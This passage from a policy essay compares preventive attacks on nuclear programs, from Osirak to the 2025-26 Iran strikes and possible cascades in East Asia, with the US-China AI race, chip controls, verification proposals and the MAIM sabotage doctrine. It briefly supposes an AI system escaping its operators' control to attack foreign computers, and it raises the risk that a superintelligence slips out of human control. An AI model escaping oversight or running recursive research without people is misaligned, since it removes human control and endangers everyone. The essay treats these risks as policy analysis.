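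In 2005 the political scientist Dan Reiter challenged this account, arguing that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium and that French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt to misuse it. In his view, the raid removed a smaller danger than Israel thought and may have made Saddam Hussein more determined to get nuclear weapons. Drawing on Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that before the raid Iraq was drifting toward the ability to build a bomb but had no organized weapons program. Afterwards Saddam released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and backed a secret effort to enrich uranium, with far more money and staff.

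Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam already wanted a bomb, which is likely, and that a working reactor would have given him a second route to one. Both sides can accept that Israel closed off one route and that Iraq then put much more effort into another, which inspectors and foreign intelligence largely missed. The crash program of 1990 failed mainly because Saddam had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. If he had not invaded, the raid might now seem to have delayed an Iraqi bomb by some years but led to a larger and better hidden program.

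*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) examines 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's program. Wartime strikes were less effective, often because attackers missed or did not know where the important plants were. The Allies had to make repeated attempts to stop a plant in occupied Norway from supplying heavy water to Germany's wartime nuclear research. British commandos failed to reach the plant in 1942, bombers set production back by a few months in November 1943, and saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the remaining heavy water in 1944.

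The sample is only sixteen attacks, and it probably overstates how well military force works because governments choose targets they expect to be able to destroy. Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that strikes worked best when the target was still far from a bomb, which is when an attacker has the weakest legal case and can expect the most criticism. Iran in 2025 was much closer to a bomb, with a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

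The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant whose location the IAEA knows, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt since then to repair or rebuild the damaged sites (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). Measured by working centrifuges, this is probably a larger setback than Israel inflicted on Iraq in 1981.

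Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium likely survived the 2025 attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The second war seems to have done little to it. The IAEA's first reports after that war began showed very little change from February, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. But inspectors had no access to the bombed sites in either period, so the lack of change reflects their lack of access more than Iran's activity.

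Netanyahu claims that in 2026 Israel killed eight more senior scientists who were working on weapons. If they were, their deaths would slow the stage after enrichment. Nobody has independently confirmed that the scientists worked on weapons, and by May the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build one had not lengthened.

The effect on Iran's intentions may prove more important than the damage. Saddam's response to Osiraq is a reason to take the Iranian clerics' demands for a bomb seriously, but the cases differ greatly. Saddam had years to build his secret program undisturbed, whereas the United States and Israel watch Iran closely and have attacked it twice. The fighting hasn't entirely stopped, and on 17 November 2026 American aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).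 An Iranian government that wants a bomb now has a stronger motive than Saddam had in 1981, but it would have to build one while enemy aircraft still operate over the country.

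## Fear that a rival's latency will spread to its neighbours

The United States spent years trying to stop nuclear programs in Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, although none of the three was likely to attack it. It did so partly because it feared a proliferation cascade, in which one state's nuclear progress leads its neighbours to seek the bomb and their progress alarms others. A distant power may worry less about the first state in a cascade than about those that might follow.

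Volpe (2024) explains in *Playing With Proliferation* why nearly all American leaders have opposed even allies getting the bomb. An ally with nuclear weapons might drag the United States into a war, as officials under Kennedy feared West Germany would if it pressed for reunification. An ally with a small, vulnerable arsenal might also feel it had to fire early in a crisis, before a stronger enemy destroyed its weapons. And if Washington accepted the bomb in one friendly country, it would struggle to refuse it to the next.

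Most Americans seem to share this general objection to new nuclear states. In a 2026 poll for the Korea Economic Institute, 91 percent opposed an Iranian bomb, 71 percent a South Korean one and 67 percent a Japanese one, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nuclear-powered, not nuclear-armed*. Sixty-six percent opposed a bomb even for Australia, one of the closest American allies. That figure roughly measures opposition to any new nuclear state, and Iran's reputation adds about 25 points.

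### What a chain needs

A neighbour will build a bomb in response only if it wants one, can make the fissile material, doubts that an ally would protect it, and withstands outside pressure to stop. If there is an 80 percent chance that it wants a bomb and a 50 percent chance of each of the other three conditions, the chance that it builds one is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent.

In the strike condition, the chance that neighbours will also build bombs adds to Δ, the loss a rival expects if the program produces a bomb. Suppose a distant power would lose 0.05 from the first state's bomb and 0.04 from each later one, and five neighbours might follow. If each has a 10 percent chance of following, Δ rises from 0.05 to 0.07. If each has a 50 percent chance, Δ rises to 0.15. With q = 0.6, s = 0.5 and c = 0.03, a strike becomes tempting once Δ passes 0.1. So two governments with the same view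 of the program can disagree about whether to attack it if they differ on how likely the neighbours are to follow.

Multiplying the four chances assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful. For many states the United States is both the protector and the main source of pressure. If it loses interest in a region, its allies have more reason to want a bomb and less reason to fear punishment for building one. If those two conditions always hold or fail together, the combined chance in the example doubles to 0.2.

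Latency can also spread without any new bombs. A neighbour that cannot risk a weapons program can still seek an enrichment plant, which the NPT allows, and cite the plant next door as a precedent. American officials worried about this kind of precedent when they argued over Japan's Tokai plant in 1977. Each new plant also adds capacity, which is one of the conditions for a later chain of weapons programs.

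### Forecasts and the record

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In 1975 there were five declared nuclear powers, plus Israel, which had undeclared weapons, and India, which had tested one device. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons. Such forecasts have continued. Henry Kissinger predicted in 2023 that Japan would go nuclear within the decade, according to *Why Japan and South Korea Won't Go Nuclear* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article reposted by QOSHE.

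Some nuclear programs did prompt others. The Soviet Union built its bomb in response to the American one, and China's first test helped push India toward nuclear explosives. Pakistan's program is usually described as a response to India's test, but its leaders launched it in 1972, after losing a war to India and two years before the test. The test gave them another reason to continue. But no Arab state has acquired nuclear weapons to match Israel's, though Iraq and Libya tried to build them, and neither South Korea nor Japan built a bomb after North Korea's first test in 2006.

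Scholars disagree about what this record means. In his 2010 dissertation, *The Nuclear Domino Myth*, Philipp Bleek argued that proliferation rarely leads to more proliferation. In *Nuclear Dominoes* (2014), Nicholas Miller replied that the fear was better founded. In his account, China's test did move other states toward the bomb, and American alarm about further proliferation led to the policies that limited it.

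Volpe's account of the 1960s supports the sequence Miller describes. After China's test, a handful of states considered nuclear weapons and some pursued them. Washington then worked with Moscow on the NPT and pressed its allies to join. Japan joined only after the United States had strengthened its security commitments and agreed to return Okinawa, which American forces had held since 1945.

Taiwan is a harder case for Bleek's view. It gave in to American demands to end its weapons program in the 1970s, but after the pressure eased, it briefly resumed secret work on plants for making fissile material in the late 1980s. Its motive had evidently remained, and American pressure had kept it from acting. Bleek's view fits other cases better. Many states that feel threatened by a neighbour's bomb lack the engineers or the money to respond, and some decide that an ally's protection is cheaper.

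Part of the disagreement is over whether to count only finished bombs, which gives few reactions, or also secret studies and abandoned programs, which gives many more. The policy question is whether restraint would last without American pressure. If Miller is right, sixty years of failed forecasts are a poor guide to what would happen if Washington stopped objecting, which it may soon do. *Friendly Proliferation and the Future of the Japan-US Alliance* (Montgomery and Yoshihara 2026) suggests that the United States is on the verge of a new debate over grand strategy that could greatly affect the spread of nuclear weapons.

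### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia is the Middle Eastern country most likely to follow Iran. In September 2023, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told Fox News that if Iran got a nuclear weapon, his country would "have to get one" too. Senior Saudis had been making similar threats for over a decade. Yet Volpe found in 2024 that the kingdom had taken few concrete steps toward building the nuclear industry it would need.

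The crown prince was also bargaining at the time for a formal American defence pact as part of a deal to normalize relations with Israel, and his threat to build the bomb made the pact look more valuable. By Volpe's standard the threat was weak because the kingdom could not make fissile material, though an enrichment plant would make it stronger.

For that reason, the terms of American nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia matter more than the interviews. In November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia announced that they had completed negotiations on a civil nuclear agreement, but the announcement left open whether the kingdom could enrich uranium. Saudi Arabia had long refused to give up that option. The United Arab Emirates gave it up in a 2009 agreement with Washington, which also lets the Emirates ask for new terms if another state in the region gets better ones. If Saudi Arabia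 is allowed to build an enrichment plant, the Emirates might therefore ask for one too, even if neither country wanted a weapon.

Saudi Arabia has also sought protection from Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, and the two signed a mutual defence pact in September 2025. The pact may reduce the danger of a cascade, because a Saudi government that trusts Pakistan has less need of its own bomb. But Iran and Israel could see it as a shortcut to a Saudi bomb.

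### South Korea's enrichment

South Korea has a far larger nuclear industry than Saudi Arabia and faces a more immediate threat. For decades its nuclear agreement with the United States kept it from enriching uranium. Kurlantzick writes that in late 2025 Washington agreed to let South Korea enrich up to 20 percent for civilian purposes. In March 2026, however, Sneider described the terms as still under negotiation and linked them to fuel for nuclear-powered submarines. The two governments' joint fact sheet of November 2025 falls between these accounts. In it, the United States promised to support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing.

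The 20 percent limit is well below weapons-grade, but enriching uranium to that level takes most of the work needed to make bomb material. RSIS points out that many planned small reactors will need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, so there is a civilian case for the higher figure. The same fuel would shorten the breakout time of any country that stockpiled it.

North Korea has denounced the plan, and its protest also helps it justify the arsenal it already has. China warned South Korea that even enrichment for power stations could have consequences, without naming them. Kurlantzick thinks these could range from economic coercion, which would hurt because China is South Korea's largest trading partner, to more aggressive military activity in nearby waters. China has more reason than North Korea to worry about what could follow. Cha (2024) warned that a South Korean bomb could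 set off a domino effect in Japan and Taiwan and tempt North Korea to strike first.

### What elites in both countries say

Victor Cha and Kristi Govella of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested part of this chain. They surveyed "strategic elites" in South Korea and Japan, meaning current and former officials, members of parliament, scholars and business leaders. In results released on 18 June 2026, 75 percent of the South Koreans and nearly 80 percent of the Japanese opposed their country having its own nuclear weapons or were unsure, according to The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons*.

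The opposition was conditional. If either country armed first, support in the other could rise rapidly, perhaps more than it would after a cut in American troops. Govella (2026), in *Behind the Headlines*, writes that a South Korean bomb or a smaller American presence could change the views of Japanese elites. South Koreans who wanted the bomb mostly wanted it to deal with North Korea, while Japanese supporters worried most about whether the American commitment would last.

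This matters to China because it links two estimates that it might otherwise make separately. Suppose China thinks Japan has a 2 percent chance of building a bomb if South Korea does not, and a 40 percent chance if it does. If South Korea's own chance is 10 percent, Japan's is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.058

If South Korea's chance rises to 20 percent, Japan's rises to 9.6 percent even though Japan has done nothing, so a South Korean enrichment plant can make China more afraid of Japan.

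Respondents were predicting their own reactions to an imagined event, and such predictions are often wrong. They also answered by the end of October 2025, before the agreement on South Korean enrichment and the 2026 war. The category "opposed or unsure" combines opponents with people who could go either way. Still, the answers give little reason to think either government is close to a decision. Cha's earlier survey of South Korean elites, in *Breaking Bad*, found 66 percent not in favour in 2024. Akiyama (2026), in *East Asia's Nuclear Drift*, similarly doubts that a wave of proliferation is imminent, but thinks the political foundations that have prevented one are eroding.

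The South Korean public is much keener on a national bomb, with 65 percent in favour in a Gallup poll of August 2026 (The Korea Times, *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament*, 2026). Of those who saw no risk that the North would start a war, 58 percent still wanted the bomb. Many people therefore want it for reasons other than fear of invasion, and removing that threat would not end the demand.

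American promises seem to reduce South Korean support for a bomb for a while. In 2023 Washington offered closer consultation on nuclear planning in the Washington Declaration and also sought South Korea's written commitment to stay non-nuclear, according to Perry World House's *Breaking Bad*. Public support for a bomb fell from 69.6 percent in 2022 to 58.5 percent in 2023, then rose to 71.4 percent in 2024, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026). But trust does not reliably go with restraint, since some surveys have found that South Koreans who trust the American commitment more are also more likely to want a bomb.

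Outside pressure may reduce public support for a South Korean bomb more than reassurance does. Kurlantzick notes that support softens considerably when people are told that a bomb would end the alliance. In a Seoul National University survey, 37 percent still favoured a bomb under "permanent" economic sanctions, according to The Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea’s nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning*. Usually, a majority is in favour.

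### Two lessons from the war on Iran

Governments watching the attacks on Iran could conclude that latency is dangerous and that a state should stay well away from the bomb. Ankit Panda, whom Sneider quotes, argues that latency deters only if the adversary believes the state could build a bomb quickly when attacked, and if the state offers a diplomatic alternative to war. In his view, Iran adopted the worst possible posture because it was close enough to a weapon to justify an attack but unwilling to take the step that might have prevented one. Sneider fears that South Korea and Japan may also be close enough to a bomb to alarm their adversaries but unable to deter them.

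Panda's argument also supports the opposite conclusion, that only a finished bomb protects a country. North Korea kept its program through decades of threats and sanctions, and nobody has attacked its plants since it tested a weapon. Libya gave up its program in 2003, and eight years later its government fell to a rebellion backed by NATO air power. President Trump's remark about telephoning a nuclear-armed Iran supports the same conclusion.

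Nuclear weapons probably discourage an attempt to destroy a state or its arsenal, but they do not stop every attack. Iran fired missiles at Israel in 2024 although Israel had nuclear weapons. A state that wants a bomb must also first pass through what analysts call the "window of vulnerability", the time between an evident move toward weapons and possession of them. Siegfried Hecker told Sneider that producing the fissile material alone would take South Korea more than two years. The window is longer still if the state wants submarine-launched missiles that could survive a first strike.

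South Korea and Japan could build nuclear weapons sooner by cooperating. Panda suggests that South Korea could supply the knowledge of how to build a weapon and Japan the fissile material. China would then face two nuclear programs at once, and would have a strong reason to act before they succeeded.

Iran is also a poor model for either country. It had fought Israel directly, had no ally willing to defend it and had barred inspectors from much of its program. A government in Seoul could reasonably decide that the important lesson is to keep its alliance and its inspectors, which differs from the two lessons usually drawn.

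South Korean support for a nuclear bomb was already high before the bombing of Iran began, and so far the war seems to have changed it only slightly. In the East Asia Institute's polls, support rose from 67.5 percent in 2025 to 69.1 percent in July 2026, a change small enough to be chance. In the Asan Institute's polls, it rose from about 76 percent to 80 percent (Asan Institute's *2026 Asan Annual Poll* (2026)).

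The war may do more to spread latency by raising energy prices. Kurlantzick reports that the loss of oil and gas from the Gulf has strengthened the case for nuclear power in Japan and South Korea, and has renewed South Korean pressure for the right to enrich. Washington also moved missile defences from South Korea to the Middle East, which gave South Koreans another reason to doubt American protection. Both changes have made enrichment more attractive in South Korea, although the war was fought partly to end it elsewhere.

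One proposal for stopping this spread is to confine enrichment and reprocessing to the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognizes. RSIS objects that this would make the treaty more unequal and the world more dependent on Russian fuel. It adds that newcomers could fairly ask why Japan may keep its plants when they may not build their own.

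## Reading national AI buildouts by the nuclear indicators

The United States and China are both building data centers on a very large scale, along with chips, power supply and AI models. Private firms do most of this work and sell mostly civilian products. But a data center, like an enrichment plant, can also serve an army, so a rival has to guess what the buildout is for.

The nuclear indicators are harder to apply here because an AI buildout has no single end product. A rival might fear automated cyberattacks, better targeting, faster weapons research or simply a larger economy. In the strike condition, q therefore has to mean the chance that the buildout gives its owner an advantage the rival could not tolerate, rather than the chance of a bomb. Two officials may disagree about q because they have different advantages in mind. Many of the largest fears concern artificial general intelligence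 (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most valuable mental work. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a RAND collection, Fearon doubts that even AGI would let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. If he is right, that limits Δ, the loss that Washington or Beijing should expect from the other's success.

### Why a data center reveals less than a centrifuge hall

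In the same collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that dual-use technologies differ in two ways that matter for arms control. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. The second is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy, which matters because inspectors examining a widely used technology will also learn about much else.

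Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same centrifuges make fuel and bomb material, but nuclear technology is a niche industry. Inspectors at an enrichment plant learn very little about the rest of a country's military or economy. West German officials worried in the 1960s about spies in their nuclear industry, but not about what inspectors would learn of the rest of the economy. AI's civilian and military uses are also hard to tell apart, and AI is used widely across both sectors, which puts it in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" for arms control. Checking what a model is for could mean examining its algorithms and training data, which may also be the basis of a firm's products and an army's systems.

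A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, partly because military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and stayed on open pads, so satellites could tell them apart. The two governments then limited missiles without inspections. Spacecraft became harder to tell apart, because one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly between 1978 and 1989. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to follow the same path as spacecraft unless governments deliberately make military systems look different.

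To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rival puts q at 0.2 and believes that huge data centers would be hosted by 95 percent of governments seeking a military advantage from AI and 90 percent of governments with only commercial aims. Seeing the data centers raises q only to 0.21. Now suppose that 50 percent of governments that want a bomb enrich uranium to 60 percent, and only 5 percent of the others do. Seeing 60 percent enrichment raises q from 0.2 to 0.71.

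### A rivalry older than the technology

Enmity is the easiest indicator to apply because it depends on the two states rather than their technology. The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and American officials considered striking China's nuclear plants in 1963–64. Their foreign policies are far apart, and China is an autocracy. Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings therefore suggest that the United States would be alarmed by almost any Chinese program with military uses. China has the same reasons to be alarmed by American programs, except that the United States is not an autocracy.

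American officials speak openly about the rivalry with China. In November 2025, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said, "We're always going to be rivals. That's natural" (Bloomberg Government, *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year*, 2025). In a speech a year later, he said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences over AI, though he also wanted a constructive relationship (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

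The leaders themselves were much warmer when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xi Jinping had greeted President Trump at the airport with a hug, and Trump told him that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that Trump has two years left in office. His assurance cannot bind his successor, which is Fearon's commitment problem. It also came only days after his government tightened controls on AI chips. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, expects rivals to believe actions over words when the two conflict, and to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions.

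### What firms hide and what governments see

Unlike a government with a peaceful enrichment plant, an AI firm has ordinary commercial reasons to hide nearly everything a rival would want to know, including how its models work and what it is testing but has not released. It also has safety reasons to withhold some capabilities. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber capabilities, so a Chinese analyst who tries the public version sees a weaker system than the one OpenAI has.

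A large data center is hard to hide because it needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, but outsiders cannot see the work done inside. A rival that finds an unknown centrifuge hall has found something the state should have declared, but no treaty requires a state to declare a data center, let alone an unreleased model.

Vaynman and Volpe assume that breakthroughs will stay fairly public, since firms need customers and investors, but they add that this visible commercial activity could serve as cover for military work. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far a rival has got, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes firms cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument needs openness as well as speed, and Astra is a reason to doubt that they will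 come together, because outsiders could use less of the model as it became more capable.

Government access to AI firms is also easy to misread. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that in May 2026 Bessent said Washington was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their strongest models and called the firms "very good partners". The Treasury was also helping the 11 largest American banks fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers could use such models against them. In 2024 Anthropic announced that it had put Claude in a top-secret environment so that the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons could test it for risks. Americans can regard all this as sensible precaution, but Beijing may see leading private laboratories working with the security services and the nuclear weapons complex, and outsiders cannot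 tell from what they observe which description is better.

Judged by secrecy alone, China's buildout might look more innocent than America's. DeepSeek and other Chinese firms have published the weights of many of their models (the numbers needed to run them), while the leading American firms mostly keep theirs private. Publishing a model shows rivals what it can do, but it also lets anyone use it, and Washington has not been reassured. Bessent said in November 2026 that the "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American firms to stay ahead (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

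### Talk of a race

American leaders have often talked about winning a race. The White House called its July 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. That November, an executive order set up the Genesis Mission to use AI in government research and compared the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. In Shenzhen, Trump said that Americans had just invented "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI, and that the United States would not allow any global regulation to restrain it. He also said that the technology had some bad elements and needed careful handling, Interfax-Ukraine reported.

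Chinese officials use milder language. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). These statements may be sincere, but a country that is behind also has good reason to ask for cooperation and shared rules. Bessent made the same point from the American side in May, when he said he did not think there would be talks with China if China were leading.

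A nuclear statement such as the Shah's has a fairly clear meaning, but "winning" in AI could refer to market share, scientific prestige, military superiority, or all three at once. Mueller advises the leader in such a race not to oversell the military potential of AGI to a nervous rival. He concedes that the American government has limited influence over how AGI is described, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate. A foreign analyst must then decide how much of what a chief executive says reflects national policy. Taken literally, Trump's claim of an invention would have been as alarming to Beijing as the announcement of a first bomb, but China's account of the summit called the talks "positive and constructive".

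### Chips at home and abroad

In AI, Washington deals with its allies and partners mainly by deciding who gets advanced chips. In May 2025, for example, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would need about as much power as five large reactors produce. A rival can see a site of that size, but will find it harder to learn who may use the chips and whether the American government could commandeer them in a crisis.

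US restrictions limit China's access to advanced chips at home and abroad. According to AsiaOne, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026 was the H200, a second-tier chip. On 16 November the US Commerce Department also restricted China's access to chips in overseas data centers, where Chinese firms had been able to rent computing power. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China could retaliate by resuming its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, since its suspension of the ban was due to expire later that month.

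China's public complaint is mostly about being cut off. This is closer to Argentina's and Brazil's resentment of nuclear suppliers than to the Soviet fear of German access to NATO nuclear weapons. Mueller suggests that even a coalition that excluded China might reassure Beijing a little, if American allies had a moderating influence on Washington. Chip controls make this less likely, because China sees the allies as part of the blockade.

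The controls also bear on whether anyone could limit AI at all. Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials or special factories, and cite DeepSeek's success despite American restrictions. But very few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, and Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Both views can be right if a shortage of chips slows a country's AI without stopping it. Chips are also among the few parts of a buildout that outsiders can try to count, though smuggling and rented computing power make the count uncertain.

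### An AI counterpart to 90 percent

An enrichment plant has a capacity, an amount of enrichment work already done, and a product that may or may not be weapons-grade. The nearest AI equivalents are a data center's power supply, the computation used to train a model, and any dangerous abilities the finished model has.

An AI buildout's power use is visible but reveals little about its purpose, just as the size of a centrifuge hall doesn't show whether it makes reactor fuel or weapons material. Training computation looks like a more promising indicator because governments have already set thresholds for it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 American executive order required firms to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until Trump revoked it in January 2025.

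With such a figure it is possible to calculate something like breakout time. Let C be the number of operations needed, N the number of chips, r the operations each chip can do per second and u the share of that speed achieved in practice. Then

time = C / (N × r × u)

For C = 10²⁶, u = 0.4 and 100,000 chips of a type Nvidia introduced in 2022 (r of about 10¹⁵), the answer is 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

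C, the computation needed for a given ability, falls as engineers find better methods, whereas the 5,400 SWU needed for one bomb's worth of uranium follow from the properties of two isotopes and will not change. If C falls to a third each year, then after two years an ability that took 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and 11,000 chips can do in 29 days what used to need 100,000. Any fixed limit therefore covers less and less of what it was meant to cover. A limit on training also does not count computation spent later, when the model is in use.

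The remaining candidate is a danger level set by the developer. OpenAI's September 2026 statement *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model would reach that level if it could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. This is the closest in spirit to 90 percent enrichment because it concerns what the product can do.

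However, OpenAI wrote the definition of a dangerous level, ran the tests and can revise the framework, whereas anyone with a sample and a mass spectrometer can measure enrichment. A country has almost no civilian reason to enrich uranium to 90 percent, but the skill needed to break into a bank's computers also helps the bank find and fix the flaws in them. Uranium has to be physically moved, while a firm can run many copies of a model at once and a thief can copy its weights and leave the original in place. Still, OpenAI's announcement gives rivals an unusual public admission that its model has reached a dangerous level. A firm that expected a hostile foreign reaction might be slower to make such an admission.

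### Alerts without inspectors

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but neither has yet agreed to let the other check anything. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal excluded chip controls. Xinhua called the exchanges candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, China Daily, 2026).

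At their summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to the channel and to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*). The White House claimed the two leaders had agreed to call the technology super intelligence (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but the Xinhua report from Shenzhen still used "AI".

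Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself.

An alert channel could prevent a serious mistake, for instance if an AI system escaped its operators' control and attacked foreign computers in a way that looked deliberate. But it depends on each government reporting its own incidents. A government secretly seeking a military advantage would not report it, so the channel adds almost nothing to m, the chance of a usable warning. The promise about military decisions is similarly weak because outsiders cannot see whether a person or a program approved an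 attack. It does at least concern conduct, which rivals can sometimes observe, though only after the harm is done.

Researchers have proposed ways to do more. Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips could occasionally record a snapshot of the model being trained, so inspectors could later compare the snapshots with the developer's account. Inspectors would also track chip sales to make sure nobody was hoarding undeclared chips. In a study of nuclear verification published the same year, Mauricio Baker concluded that verifying compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear treaties, provided governments first developed secure and affordable methods that did not expose private information.

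Vaynman and Volpe consider an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed because they think effective checks on the leading models would expose algorithms and data. They doubt Baker's condition, that inspectors can confirm how chips were used without learning what the model contains. If inspectors can do this, it matters much less how deeply AI is embedded in the economy. Their methods would also have to convince two governments that suspect each other of spying. For now this is a hope, and neither government has offered to try it.

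Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms that would make military AI recognizable. Members could put verifiable watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and require them to reach decisions by steps that people can follow. Countries that wanted the best military AI would have to accept the same rules, much as buyers of nuclear equipment accept safeguards. Firms would join to keep access to lucrative markets.

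A watermark proves that a system is military, but a state planning to cheat would leave it off, so an unmarked system may not be civilian. Vaynman and Volpe answer that adopting standards early makes later cheating harder. They point to Iran, which had more trouble hiding its nuclear work because it had already accepted safeguards. The analogy is fair, but Iran's plants came to light because there were physical sites to find. The cartel would also need China and the United States as members, but Trump rejects any international control and the two countries are fighting over chips.

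### Which nuclear findings carry over

| Nuclear finding | Does it apply to AI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Old enemies and autocracies attract more attack plans | Probably, as a guide to who will be alarmed | It describes the states, not the technology |
| A rising state cannot credibly promise restraint | Yes in principle | It needs only an expected shift in power |
| A hidden plant is evidence of a weapons aim | Mostly not | Firms hide models for commercial and safety reasons |
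| Breakout time shows how long outsiders have to act | No | The computation required keeps falling |
| Latency alone does not make a state a target more often | No evidence | Two leading states and a few years of data |
| Leaders' statements have no clear link to disputes | No evidence | Race talk has no agreed meaning to code |
| Alliances reassure the protector more than the rival | No evidence | China objects mainly to being denied chips |
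| Inspection favours waiting if warnings come in time | Untested | There are no inspectors |

Even the findings that seem to carry over come from Fuhrmann and Kreps's data on programs in countries without nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both have large arsenals. Each can therefore be very worried about the other's AI without taking violent action, so signs of alarm will predict action less well than they did for Iraq or Syria.

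The evidence of alarm is also thin. Historians know how seriously American officials took the possibility of a West German bomb because they can read the intelligence reports. For AI, the available sources are mostly speeches, summit readouts and trade rules, written with customers, voters and negotiating partners in mind. Bessent's remark that Chinese models are dangerous might reflect a classified assessment or might be an argument for keeping chips out of China.

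## Whether an AI buildout could provoke a preventive attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that the great powers would sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects if they had to, and that this prospect would keep any of them from trying to dominate the rest. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, when the paper was published.

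The concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it and kept control could dominate every other state, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other countries have little fear of Dutch uranium centrifuges, but a country that built superintelligence could alarm even its friends, who might trust its intentions and still fear an accident.

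### What the threat depends on

MAIM works only if rivals can detect a dangerous AI project early and easily damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals can detect one, because the largest data centers are hard to hide and spies can get inside AI firms. Rivals could escalate from spying and secret interference in a training run to open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and then to bombing.

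The states also need some idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues most fear "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds a better one. They want governments to make known in advance how they would escalate, and to use inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones. They also want data centers built far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. Iran did the opposite at Fordow, where it built an enrichment plant inside a mountain. Building far from cities makes a country's own data centers easier to attack, on the theory that a rival who can easily stop a project has less reason to panic about it.

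### The objections, and some answers

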